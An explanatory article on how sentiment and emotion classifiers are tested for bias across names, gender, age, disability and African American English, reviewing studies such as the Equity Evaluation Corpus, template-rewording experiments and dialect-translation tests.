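# Testing sentiment and emotion classifiers for bias across dialects, demographic groups and relationships

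## What sentiment and emotion classifiers measure, and what counts as bias

A sentiment classifier is a program that scores how positive or negative a text is. An emotion classifier does the same for emotions such as anger, joy or fear, and some emotion classifiers work on recorded speech. The sentence "I am furious about the delay" has negative sentiment and expresses anger. The term "affect model" covers any system that produces scores or labels of either kind.

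Organisations use affect models to analyse text that nobody has time to read. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) lists product reviews, well-being monitoring, mental health and hiring among the current uses. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024) reviews 154 research papers, including work on customer-service email, on spotting people at risk of self-harm from their posts, and on the emotional tone of central bank statements. Social scientists are heavy users too. Over 20,000 scientific articles have used LIWC, a word-counting program, according to its publisher (LIWC, *Discover The World of Words*).

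A wrong score on one product review does little harm because it is one of thousands. In hiring or mental health, the score may be about one person. If a classifier makes more errors for speakers of one dialect or members of one group, those people are the ones harmed. Researchers have tried to measure this bias.

### Three ways to produce a score

The simplest method is a word list. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) describe a free tool of the same name for scoring social media posts. They gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations, and ten paid online raters scored each one, out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The researchers kept the roughly 7,500 items that had a non-zero average score and ratings that did not vary too widely. "Good" scored 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

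Five rules then adjust these values. Exclamation marks and capital letters push a score further from zero. Words like "extremely" strengthen the word they modify, while words like "marginally" weaken it. A negation among the three words before a scored word reverses the sign of its score. When a sentence contains "but", VADER halves the scores before it and raises the scores after it by half. In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", "great" contributes 3.1 × 0.5 = 1.55 and "horrible" contributes −2.5 × 1.5 = −3.75, for a total of −2.2. VADER rescales totals to lie between −1 and 1. In their tests, Hutto and Gilbert set the cut-offs for neutral texts at −0.05 and +0.05.

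LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is simpler still. It counts the words in a text that appear on a given list and divides by the text's total word count. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words, which scores 5.0%. This share of words is easy to misread as an amount of happiness. Hutto and Gilbert point out that a LIWC-style count gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score, because each contains one positive word.

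Anyone can open a word list and see why a text got its score. The weakness is that a word starts with the same value no matter who writes it, and a word missing from the list adds nothing to the score.

A fine-tuned language model gets its scores from labelled examples. The starting point is a network such as BERT, which Google researchers had already trained on a large body of text and which therefore carries a good deal of information about how words go together. Researchers then continue the training on texts that people have labelled for emotion. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, built a widely used set of such labels, and the procedure went like this:

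1. They selected 58,009 comments from the discussion site Reddit.
2. Three raters looked at each comment and picked one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral". If no two of them agreed on any emotion, two more raters joined.
3. The researchers threw out every label that only one rater had chosen. That left 93% of the comments with at least one label, and they used four fifths of these for training.
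4. They added a final layer to BERT that puts out a separate number between 0 and 1 for each emotion. Training adjusts the network so that the number goes up for emotions the raters chose and down for the rest.

To turn a classifier's scores into a yes or a no, someone has to choose a cut-off. Dorn and colleagues, who ran a GoEmotions model on tweets, counted an emotion as present at a score of 0.05 or higher, which is a low cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the real anger but also raises more false alarms, so two teams using different cut-offs can get different error rates from the same model.

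The third method is to ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift to this method from models trained for one task. The user writes an instruction and pastes in the text, and the model returns the label as text. In one prompt, Dorn and colleagues listed seven emotions with near-synonyms for each, asked which ones the author intended, and requested an intensity from 1 to 3 in a fixed format that another program could process. Some versions added three solved examples, and some of those also spelled out the reasoning.

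This approach doesn't require anyone to collect emotion labels. The model's associations between words and feelings come from its general training, so there is no word list to inspect and no known group of raters to examine. Prompt wording can also affect the results. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) found that results on English text depended heavily on how the question was phrased. Dorn and colleagues found less variation. Five of their six prompts did about equally well, and the sixth, which set out the emotions with arrows, did clearly worse. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies and may be less sensitive to prompt wording.

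Researchers still use the older tools. Dorn and colleagues looked at 21 papers from 2023 and 2024 with "emotion" in the title, from four venues that publish computational social science. They found four uses of word lists, six of BERT-type models, and four new fine-tuned large language models.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Suppose an airline cancels someone's flight home. She is close to tears, but she posts a joke about the airline, and a stranger who reads it decides that she is angry. The felt emotion is what the author experienced, the expressed emotion is what she meant to convey, and the perceived emotion is what a reader takes from the text. A classifier that outputs "anger" here is correct only if the standard is perceived emotion.

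In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) measured how much the three differ. They collected 7,200 social media posts from the people who had written them. Each author named the emotion that the event behind the post had caused and the emotion that the post expressed. The main emotion differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of posts that expressed joy to 15% of those that expressed disgust. Three readers then labelled each of 1,440 posts. F1, which measures how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1, was .57 between readers but only .47 between readers and authors. Readers can therefore share a misreading, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have identified the author's emotion correctly.

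Readers, rather than writers, supply most of the labels in emotion datasets. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 earlier datasets, 13 of which were labelled by crowd workers, experts or trained annotators. The exception was ISEAR, a 1990s survey in which people described occasions when they had felt one of seven given emotions. There are other author-labelled datasets, such as WRIME, a collection of Japanese posts, but they take more time and money to build.

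Instructions to raters can suggest that labels record the writer's emotion when they actually record the reader's perception. GoEmotions raters had to identify the emotions "expressed by the writer", but they saw only the comment, with no indication of its author or forum, so they recorded their own perception. The VADER word scores are even further removed from the writer's emotion. Hutto and Gilbert asked raters to choose the value that "most other people" would choose, and paid a bonus to those who came close to the group average. They then tested the finished tool against the average judgement of 20 readers per tweet, and it did about as well as an individual reader (a correlation of 0.881 against 0.888). This shows that VADER predicts an average reader's judgement well, but the test did not include judgements from the people who wrote the tweets.

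More recent datasets are explicit about this limitation. BRIGHTER, with nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, defines its target as the emotion that most people think the speaker might have felt. *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, a competition for emotion-detection systems, took the same approach. Its organisers' 2025 report does not claim to know speakers' true emotions, because a short text is not enough to determine them.

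A single label also loses some information about perceived emotion. In BRIGHTER, annotators rate each emotion from 0 to 3. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rate it 1 or more and the average exceeds 0.5. If two of five annotators give a 1 and the rest give a 0, the average is 0.4 and the final label is "absent", although two annotators saw the emotion. Muhammad and colleagues publish the individual ratings for this reason, but training a model on the final labels leaves out those two ratings.

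Whether this matters depends on how the classifier is used. A company that wants to know how a complaint will strike other customers needs perceived emotion, and reader labels suit it well. Someone who monitors well-being wants to know what the writer felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a significant mismatch between third-party labels and writers' own labels. The mismatch was smaller when the annotator and writer were demographically similar.

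### Dialect, and African American English in particular

The readers' background matters most when the author writes in a dialect the readers don't speak. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular patterns of grammar, sound and vocabulary. Researchers testing affect models have most often studied African American English (AAE), which some call African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) write in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* that millions of people across the United States speak it. Not all African Americans speak AAE, and some people from other groups do.

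AAE has grammatical rules that affect meaning. The habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "I be out every Friday" describes a routine. A reader who takes "be" for a mistaken "am" misses that information. In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation, so "He ain't got no car" means that he has no car. The completive "done", as in "she done left already", marks an action as finished.

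Each kind of classifier could misread such text. A word list lacks some of the words. Blodgett and colleagues checked Twitter vocabulary against a dictionary of 627,685 words, and 79.1% of the words most typical of African American neighbourhoods were missing from it, compared with 58.2% of the words most typical of white ones. A rule that reversed the score at every negative word would misread negative concord, because it would reverse the score twice. A fine-tuned model can learn the mistakes of raters who do not know the dialect, and a large language model's grasp of the dialect depends on its training text.

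These are reasons to expect problems, but they don't show that problems occur. Blodgett and colleagues warned in 2016 that sentiment analysis might mischaracterise the opinions of dialect speakers. In 2025, Dorn and colleagues reported that the better models they tested falsely flagged anger in AAE more than twice as often as in General American English, the variety common in American media and universities.

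### Score gaps and error gaps

Researchers test for bias in two main ways. One is to change only the group a text mentions, or only the dialect it uses, and check whether the output changes. If a sentence gets an anger score of 0.40 with one name in it and 0.47 with another, the score gap is 0.07. The test needs no labels, because the two sentences should get the same score whatever the correct score is. Without labels, however, it cannot show which score is closer to the correct one.

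The other way is to compare how often the model is wrong on real texts from two groups. The difference is an error gap, and measuring it requires labels to serve as the right answers. A higher average anger score for one group is not in itself an error gap, because that group's texts may really contain more anger.

"How often the model is wrong" can mean several things:

- The false positive rate is the share of texts without the emotion that the model says contain it.
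- The false negative rate is the share of texts with the emotion in which the model misses it.
- Precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are correct. The BERT model of Demszky and colleagues had a precision of .79 on gratitude, where words like "thanks" give the game away, and .36 on anger. By the raters' labels, nearly two thirds of the comments it called angry were not.

Overall accuracy, the share of texts the model gets right, can hide large differences in these rates. In an invented example, a classifier checks 100 texts from each of two groups for anger, and 20 texts in each group are labeled angry.

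| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, and flagged as angry | 8 | 16 |
| Angry, but missed | 12 | 4 |
| Not angry, but flagged as angry | 4 | 12 |
| Not angry, and not flagged | 76 | 68 |
| **Accuracy** | 84% | 84% |
| **False positive rate** | 4 of 80 = 5% | 12 of 80 = 15% |
| **False negative rate** | 12 of 20 = 60% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| **Precision** | 8 of 12 = 67% | 16 of 28 = 57% |

A calm writer in Group B is three times as likely as a calm writer in Group A to be labeled angry, but an audit that reported only accuracy would miss this difference. A researcher who counted flags would find 28 angry texts in Group B and 12 in Group A, and would wrongly conclude that Group B is more than twice as angry, when the two groups are equally angry. The classifier also misses most of the anger in Group A, which puts that group at a disadvantage if a flag brings help. Which error is worse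 depends on what happens to people after their texts are scored.

Precision depends on how common the emotion is. For example, a classifier might have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% for every group. In a group with 50 angry texts out of 100, it makes 40 correct flags and 5 false ones, a precision of 89%. In a group with 10 angry texts out of 100, it makes 8 correct flags and 9 false ones, a precision of 47%. A gap in precision alone may therefore reflect a difference in how often the groups are angry, even when the classifier's error rates are the same for both.

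All of these measures also depend on the labels being correct. In the table, the 12 false alarms in Group B might be friendly banter that outsiders tend to mistake for anger. If outsiders supply the labels, those 12 texts are labeled angry and the classifier's flags count as correct. Its false positive rate for Group B falls to zero and its accuracy rises to 96%, so it appears to work better for Group B than for Group A, even though its output hasn't changed.

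An auditor who wants to rule this out has to know who the annotators were. Demszky and colleagues report that all 82 GoEmotions raters were native English speakers from India, and they caution that this probably affects both the labels and the error rates of any model trained on them. But Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found over 50 papers that introduced a new emotion dataset, and only a few mentioned collecting any demographic information about the annotators.

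## Swapping names and identity words in fixed sentences

In an identity-swap test, a researcher changes only a name or an identity word in a sentence and looks for a score gap. The test needs no labels, so annotators' misreadings cannot distort it. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the first such benchmark for sentiment systems, the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), and used it on 219 entries in an international competition.

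### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Eleven templates produce all the sentences in the corpus. Seven have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "PERSON made me feel EMOTION". The other four mention a person but no emotion, as in "I saw PERSON in the market".

The person slot takes 60 entries. Twenty are first names associated with African Americans, such as Ebony and Jamel, and twenty are associated with European Americans, such as Amanda and Josh. Half of the names in each set are women's. The other twenty entries form ten matched pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". The emotion slot takes 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The words for each emotion vary in strength, so the anger words include both "annoyed" and "enraged". Each of the seven emotion templates therefore gives 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences and each of the other four gives 60, for a total of 8,640.

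Entrants in the competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1, had to predict on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly a tweet expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive it was. Fifty teams sent in 219 sets of predictions, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad count each set as one system. The teams also had to score a second file of sentences, the EEC, whose origin the organisers did not explain. The teams learned its purpose only after the competition, so they could not adjust their systems to it.

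In the gender test, a system predicts the sadness of "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and of the same sentence with "my dad". For example, scores of 0.71 and 0.69 would give a gap of 0.02. The researchers calculate ten gaps for this template and emotion word, one for each matched pair like "my mom" and "my dad". They add an eleventh, the average score for the 20 women's names minus the average for the 20 men's names. There are 144 combinations of template and emotion word (7 × 20, plus the four templates without an emotion word), so each system gets 144 × 11 = 1,584 gaps.

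A paired t-test then checks whether the average gap differs from zero by more than chance would explain:

t = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √number of gaps)

If the average gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.05, t is 0.01 ÷ (0.05 ÷ √1,584), or about 8. With 219 systems and two tests each, some would fail by chance at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore divided the threshold by 438, so a system fails only if t is about 3.9 or more. A significant gap in this test is consistent but can still be small, and the invented system fails easily with an average gap of only a hundredth of the scale.

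The race test is similar but cruder. No African American name has a European American counterpart, so the researchers compared the average scores for the two sets of 20 names in each of the 144 combinations.

In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's tables, 167 of the 219 systems (76%) gave consistently higher scores to one gender, and 186 (85%) did so for one race. The table shows how many systems scored each gender and each race higher.

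| Predicted | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positive sentiment | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

Most systems scored a sentence higher for anger, fear and sadness, and lower for joy, when it contained an African American name. The gender results are more mixed.

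The gaps were mostly small. In systems with a significant difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 for gender and about 0.01 for race. The pair with the largest gap, 0.34, was a gender pair. Race gaps were more common but smaller, probably in part because averaging over 20 names smooths out the quirks of single names and makes a small, steady difference easier to detect.

A system could pass the test and still react strongly to gender words. The 12 anger systems with no significant gender difference had average gaps of 0.042 in favour of one gender and 0.043 in favour of the other, which cancelled out. These gaps were about twice the size of those in the systems that failed. Most of the systems that passed were also poor at scoring real tweets.

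The source of the bias is less clear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. It predicted slightly more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with European American names, the reverse of the usual pattern, but the gaps were tiny. The usual pattern therefore probably came from the outside resources that many teams had added, such as emotion word lists and models trained on other text.

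### Age, disability and other languages

*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) tested for age bias by swapping words in real sentences instead of templates. The researchers took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers, changed "old" to "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. The "young" versions were 66% more likely to score positive rather than neutral, but there was no clear difference in how often the two versions scored negative. When analysed individually, only four of the 15 tools showed the positive effect.

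Some of that gap may be legitimate. One of the bloggers' sentences, "Old age is worth waiting for", makes little sense if it is changed to be about youth. But a further experiment showed that training data can create age bias. Díaz and colleagues trained a classifier on over a million tweets, which an earlier project had labelled automatically by their emoticons. On average, it gave the "young" sentences a probability of being positive that was 0.067 higher than for the "old" ones. When they removed the tweets that mentioned "old" or "young" and retrained it, the difference fell to 0.006.

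In *Automated Ableism*, Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) tested for disability bias using 1,920 sentences generated from ten templates, such as "I have a GROUP friend". They filled the slot with clinical terms ("hearing loss"), everyday terms ("deaf", "blind"), terms for people without a disability ("neurotypical") or common adjectives ("new", "big"). A control set had no group word. Compared with the control sentences, clinical terms lowered VADER's score by an average of 0.25, and everyday terms lowered the score of TextBlob, another free tool, by 0.21. Both tools score from −1 to 1. Even allowing for this wider scale, these gaps are several times larger than the typical gap in the EEC results. Swapping the terms into 4,201 sentences based on real tweets and Reddit posts gave similar results.

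The likely cause is that some tools give a word the same negative value in every sentence. Words such as "loss" and "depression" usually describe something bad. But in "I have a deaf friend", "deaf" describes a person rather than a feeling, and a tool that has given the word a negative value will still lower the sentence's score.

Most fairness datasets are only in English, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) worked with native speakers to adapt the EEC templates to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, with 3,200 to 4,928 gender pairs per language. They also tested for racial or anti-immigrant bias in every language except Chinese. Translating the templates was not enough. In Spanish, for example, the adjective has to agree with the person's gender, so the swap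 changes two words instead of one.

Their classifiers learned from Amazon reviews to give one to five stars, so a gap could run from −4 to 4. When the type of model and amount of training data were the same, the classifiers in the other languages tended to be more biased than those in English, and the bias was often against men. Classifiers built on pre-trained language models were less biased than simple ones trained only on the reviews. When a sentence mentioned a minority, the simple German classifier sometimes changed its rating from very positive to very negative, while the pre-trained one more often changed from neutral to negative. Pre-training also has risks. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) used the same test sentences to compare classifiers trained in one language with classifiers that carry over what they learned from others, and found that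 this transfer can make bias worse.

### Rewording the templates

A benchmark with eleven templates tests a classifier on only eleven phrasings. The 1,584 gender gaps are not independent measurements, because they reuse the same few sentences. If the results depend on the phrasing, adding more names to the templates will not correct for that.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested this directly in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by writing 40 rewordings of the seven EEC templates with emotion words, all of which kept the original meaning. For example, they changed "The situation makes PERSON feel EMOTION" to "PERSON is feeling EMOTION due to the situation". They then ran the gender test separately for each template on one sentiment model, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The model scored sentences about men significantly more positively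 for six of the seven original templates, and there was no significant difference for the seventh.

Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the result. In nine, a significant bias in favour of men disappeared, in three, one appeared, and in one, the bias reversed to favour women. An auditor who chose different phrasings could have reached a different conclusion about the same model.

This is a serious problem for claims about any single template, but less so for claims about the model as a whole. Some of the nine gaps that lost significance may have shrunk only slightly. The model still scored men significantly more positively on 25 of the 35 rewordings of the six biased templates, so the overall finding holds, though in a weaker form.

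Tests that rely on one template are much less reliable. Seshadri and colleagues also looked at a common test in which a language model fills in a blank in the template "PERSON is TRAIT". With that wording, the model linked about 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

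Changes of style can have a similar effect. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 pairs of sentences to measure how often a language model gave a stereotype a higher probability than the same sentence about a different group. It tested language models in general, not sentiment scores, but used the same swap. In one pair, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave an insult about Latinos a higher probability than the same insult about Asians. Adding "It's important to acknowledge that:" to the start of both sentences reversed the order.

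Over the whole set, though, such opening phrases moved each of the eight models' average bias score by less than two percentage points. Rewriting the sentences in informal English lowered the average by 4 to 8 points. So meaningless changes to single sentences can average out over a large test set, but the effect of a consistent style doesn't. A benchmark in tidy written English may give the wrong figure for a classifier used mostly on casual messages.

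### Wider and more natural sentence sets

One remedy is to use more sentences and vary them more. *CALM* (2023) did this for language models by drawing its templates from many existing datasets instead of writing a handful by hand. Other studies use language models to write the sentences. *BiasTestGPT* (2023) found that sentences written by ChatGPT sometimes gave a different estimate of the same bias than hand-made templates did. It also noted that natural sentences contain extra details, which may affect the score.

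The most direct reply for sentiment analysis is *BTC-SAM* (2025), by Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues. A language model writes a sentence about a member of some group, rewrites it for other groups, and then varies the words and grammar. The main set contains 5,898 test cases and 5,693 different words, compared with 135 in the EEC. The researchers tested 14 popular sentiment models on the new set and counted a case as failed if changing the group moved the score by more than 0.2. For race, 11.2% of the new cases failed, compared with 7.2% of the EEC's. For gender, the rates were close, at 5.8% and 4.7%.

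Phrasing can affect whether a test sentence reveals bias. In one pair from this set, the models treated "he" and "she" alike when the sentence began "He immersed himself in coding" but differently when it began "Immersed in coding, he effortlessly created". For each model, about 118 of the original sentences revealed a bias, and rewording revealed one in about 58 cases where the original had not.

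Kardkovács and colleagues take this as evidence that varied sentences find more bias. It is also an example of the instability that Seshadri and colleagues complained about. Repeatedly rewording a sentence and counting only the new failures will find more bias each time, so the extra 58 cases are little help in estimating how biased the models are on average. They do show that finding no bias with a few templates is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

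Machine-written sentences also need checking. The researchers discarded 2,248 cases, some automatically and some by hand. In one, the model turned a Christian Sunday school into a Muslim "Friday school", which to their knowledge doesn't exist. In another, a rewrite for a different ethnic group also changed the restaurant's food and neighbourhood, so a score gap could come from the neighbourhood rather than the ethnic group.

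*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) provides better evidence that wide sets work. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to write about 1,000 templates for each task, including sentiment, and swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies. They collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 language models. They also repeated the test with real news articles, tweets and financial texts, replacing the name in each with a slot. For one large Llama model in English, the correlation between bias scores from machine-written and real text was between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the dataset.

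Two things limit how far this carries over to people's names. First, models' training data contains a great deal about every well-known politician and much less about an unknown Latoya or Heather. Second, the bias score is relative. For each template, Elbouanani and colleagues subtract the average score over all names from each name's score, then divide by the standard deviation. If a model's scores for 200 countries differ only in the third decimal place, a country that is 0.002 above the average can still get a bias score of +2. The bias score is therefore good for ranking names, but it doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter.

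### Swap tests on large language models

The EEC was used to test systems from 2018. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same gaps in six large language models, including GPT-5-mini. The researchers took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the gender in each, and asked the models to choose from 26 emotions. They then tested, for each model and emotion, whether the label came up more often for men or for women.

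Their table contains 155 such tests, and only four have a p-value below 0.05, when chance would produce about eight. GPT-5-mini had none. Herbert and colleagues present their work as a study of how to reduce gender bias in these models, but there is little sign of overall bias in their figures. Their method could have missed some bias because it compared totals. If a model switched from "anger" to "sadness" for a woman in one description and did the opposite in another, the totals would show no difference. The EEC's pair-by-pair comparison is more sensitive.

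Language models still show name preferences in other tasks. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose which of two first names should fill a blank in a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. Gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the popularity of the name and race. But the preferences depended heavily on the sentence, so wording is still a problem with newer models.

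The swap test has also taken a new form. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to rate places on qualities such as how intelligent their residents are, then repeated the test with four rewordings. The bias was no weaker under the original wording, so the models had not simply learned to pass a published test. For GPT-6 Luna, the rewordings had the most effect on how often it refused to answer. When places were given as map coordinates, it refused 10% of the original questions about intelligence and 61% when the rating scale was reversed. A refusal leaves a swap test without one of the two scores it compares.

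### Polarity association bias

Swap tests show that a name can shift a score, but not why. One explanation is that models have learned to link certain words with good or bad feelings and apply the link even when the text expresses neither. Chen, Karimi and colleagues call this polarity association bias in *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (2025). In their example, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, on the grounds that the writer was not looking forward to the working week.

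The researchers took about 20,000 tweets and Reddit comments that human annotators had marked as neutral and, without swapping any words, asked five language models whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The models labelled 62% to 91% of them as positive or negative, depending on the model and dataset. Models fine-tuned on the same datasets made this error on 27% of the tweets and 21% of the comments.

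That comparison favors the fine-tuned models, which had learned from examples how these particular annotators separated neutral text from the rest. When Chen and colleagues ran the model trained on tweets on the Reddit comments, its error rate was 57%. Part of the language models' apparent error therefore probably comes from a different threshold for what counts as neutral. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

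The models' errors on neutral texts varied with the kinds of words the texts contained. The researchers used LIWC to measure the share of words in each text that belonged to categories such as family, work and leisure. They then grouped the texts by that share and calculated how often a model misclassified the texts in each group. The more work words a neutral text contained, the more often DeepSeek labeled it negative (a correlation of 0.77 in one dataset). The more leisure words it contained, the more often Gemma labeled it positive (0.74). In the Reddit comments, four of the five models wrongly labeled texts positive more often when they contained more words about men, and DeepSeek wrongly labeled such texts negative more often.

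These correlations look stronger than they would for individual texts because each text received the error rate of its group, which removes the variation within groups. They also do not establish a cause, since texts about work and leisure differ in many other ways.

Still, the idea fits the earlier results. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that gender gaps tended to be larger in the four templates without an emotion word. "I saw my brother in the market" has no emotional content, so a classifier's associations with "brother" have more effect on its score. If that is right, identity words should matter most in flat, factual messages, where there is the least basis for detecting anger or sadness.

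### Who is mentioned and who is writing

A swap test changes only the person mentioned in a sentence, so it doesn't compare text by different writers. In the EEC, Ebony is someone the speaker had a conversation with, and the researchers wrote every sentence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad state that they did not examine whether systems are less accurate on text written by some groups. The corpus contains no AAE grammar, so a classifier could score Ebony and Amanda identically and still misread every tweet in AAE. Later researchers swapped the dialect instead, by translating the same sentence from one dialect into another.

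The EEC also has no correct scores, so a classifier that gave every sentence 0.5 would pass. *Seeing Is Locating* attributes GPT-6 Luna's near-zero bias score to its rating almost everything close to the middle of the scale. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give a related warning that a model can pass their tests and still do harm, because the tests detect only the biases they were designed to measure.

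Made-up sentences also cannot show whether classifiers misjudge women's feelings more often than men's. The template sentence "My daughter feels devastated" describes no real person's emotion, so there is nothing to check the classifier's score against. Answering that question requires text by real authors who have reported their own emotions.

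## Testing on text written in different dialects

In 2016, Blodgett and colleagues warned that sentiment analysis could mischaracterise the opinions of dialect speakers or omit them altogether. They tested programs that identify a tweet's language or work out its grammatical structure, rather than sentiment tools, and found that these programs did worse on AAE-like tweets than on tweets associated with white speakers. Errors in language identification can cause such omissions. If a researcher keeps only English tweets and the program mistakes an AAE tweet for another language, that tweet never reaches the sentiment classifier.

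Blodgett and colleagues also built a corpus of AAE-like tweets, which most later studies of AAE draw on. Because Twitter does not record users' race, they took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that carried coordinates and looked up the racial make-up of each neighbourhood in census data. They then used a statistical model to identify words typical of African American neighbourhoods. The 830,000 tweets in the corpus come from users whose vocabulary closely matched those neighbourhoods. As a check, they searched for the habitual "be" before a verb and found it about 12 times as often as in a similar corpus for white neighbourhoods. The method works well for large numbers of tweets, but nobody asked the users how they speak, and any single tweet may contain no AAE.

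Researchers have since tested sentiment tools in three ways. Some compare naturally occurring texts that contain more or less African American English, some translate a tweet from one dialect into another, and some check classifiers against labels from speakers of each dialect.

### Natural text with and without AAE expressions

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared the scores of texts that people had actually written or spoken. They tested three sentiment tools: VADER and TextBlob, which rely on word lists, and Flair, which learned from labelled examples. They also tested three tools that score toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. The texts were of three kinds:

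- 500 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' data, half of them AAE
- automatic captions from 634 YouTube film reviews
- transcripts of interviews with African American speakers from several regions and with white speakers from central Ohio

All the reviews were of highly acclaimed films, so a negative score is less likely to be explained by a bad film. The researchers measured dialect by counting expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE with over 1,800 entries.

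They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant. Their controls included parts of speech and LIWC categories such as swearing. With these controls, VADER gave more negative scores to texts with more AAE expressions in the tweets and film reviews, and Flair did so in the interviews. TextBlob showed no significant effect in any setting. Google's Perspective, one of the toxicity tools, gave texts with more AAE expressions higher toxicity scores in all three settings, so the evidence of bias is weaker for sentiment than for toxicity.

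Resende and colleagues conclude that word lists tend to be less biased than machine learning, but one of their examples shows the limits of that advantage. They compare a sentence about friends on a porch with a version that has AAE spellings and a reclaimed form of the n-word. Flair's score falls from 0.98 to −0.73, while the two word-list tools, VADER and TextBlob, give both versions 0. For VADER, the researchers used only the part of its output that measures negative content. Neither word-list tool detected anything negative in either version, but both would also miss the anger in a furious sentence if its angry words weren't on their lists.

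The researchers also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. They took sentences from the top and bottom 2.5% of each tool's scores and used a language model to measure how similar their meanings were. In 187 of 243 such pairs from the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions, and in 30 it had fewer. In the film reviews, it had more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209. These counts combine sentiment and toxicity tools, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from sentiment. The similarity threshold was also loose (0.5 on a scale that ends at 1), and longer sentences can contain more AAE expressions.

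A bigger problem is that the measure of dialect barely separates the groups. By the researchers' totals, the film reviewers they took to be African American used 1.03 of the listed expressions per sentence, and so did the other reviewers. In the interviews, the figure was 0.96 for African American speakers and 0.97 for white Ohioans. The list probably includes many ordinary words that have a special sense in AAE, and counting them doesn't show which sense the speaker meant. The reviews and interviews therefore show more about how the tools respond to certain words than about how they treat AAE speakers.

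These differences would not show a gap in error rates even if dialect were measured perfectly, because the texts have no sentiment labels. People who used more AAE expressions may have been talking about sadder things or may have liked the film less.

### The same tweet in two dialects

Translation keeps the topic the same and, like swapping names, needs no labels. In 2025, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, took 5,000 AAE tweets from the Twitter corpus and had GPT-4o-mini translate them into Standard American English (SAE), the variety of formal and professional writing. Language models then labelled both versions as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The Dialectic Group Invariance score (DGI) is the share of tweets that keep their label:

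DGI = (1/N) × Σ 1( f(xᵢ in AAE) = f(xᵢ in SAE) )

N is the number of tweets, f is the model's label, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The example below uses extracts from three of the study's tweets. Claude 3 Haiku gave the labels in the top row, and the other labels are invented.

| Tweet | Label in AAE | Label in SAE | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please give me the strength cuz these ppl irking my nerves" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
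| "This man supposed to buy my car tomorrow" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I like him too much to stop" | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Two of the three labels match, so the DGI is 2/3, or 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if the labels in the top row were swapped, because the score measures inconsistency and does not show which dialect is at a disadvantage. As with the EEC, a model that gave every text the same answer would pass.

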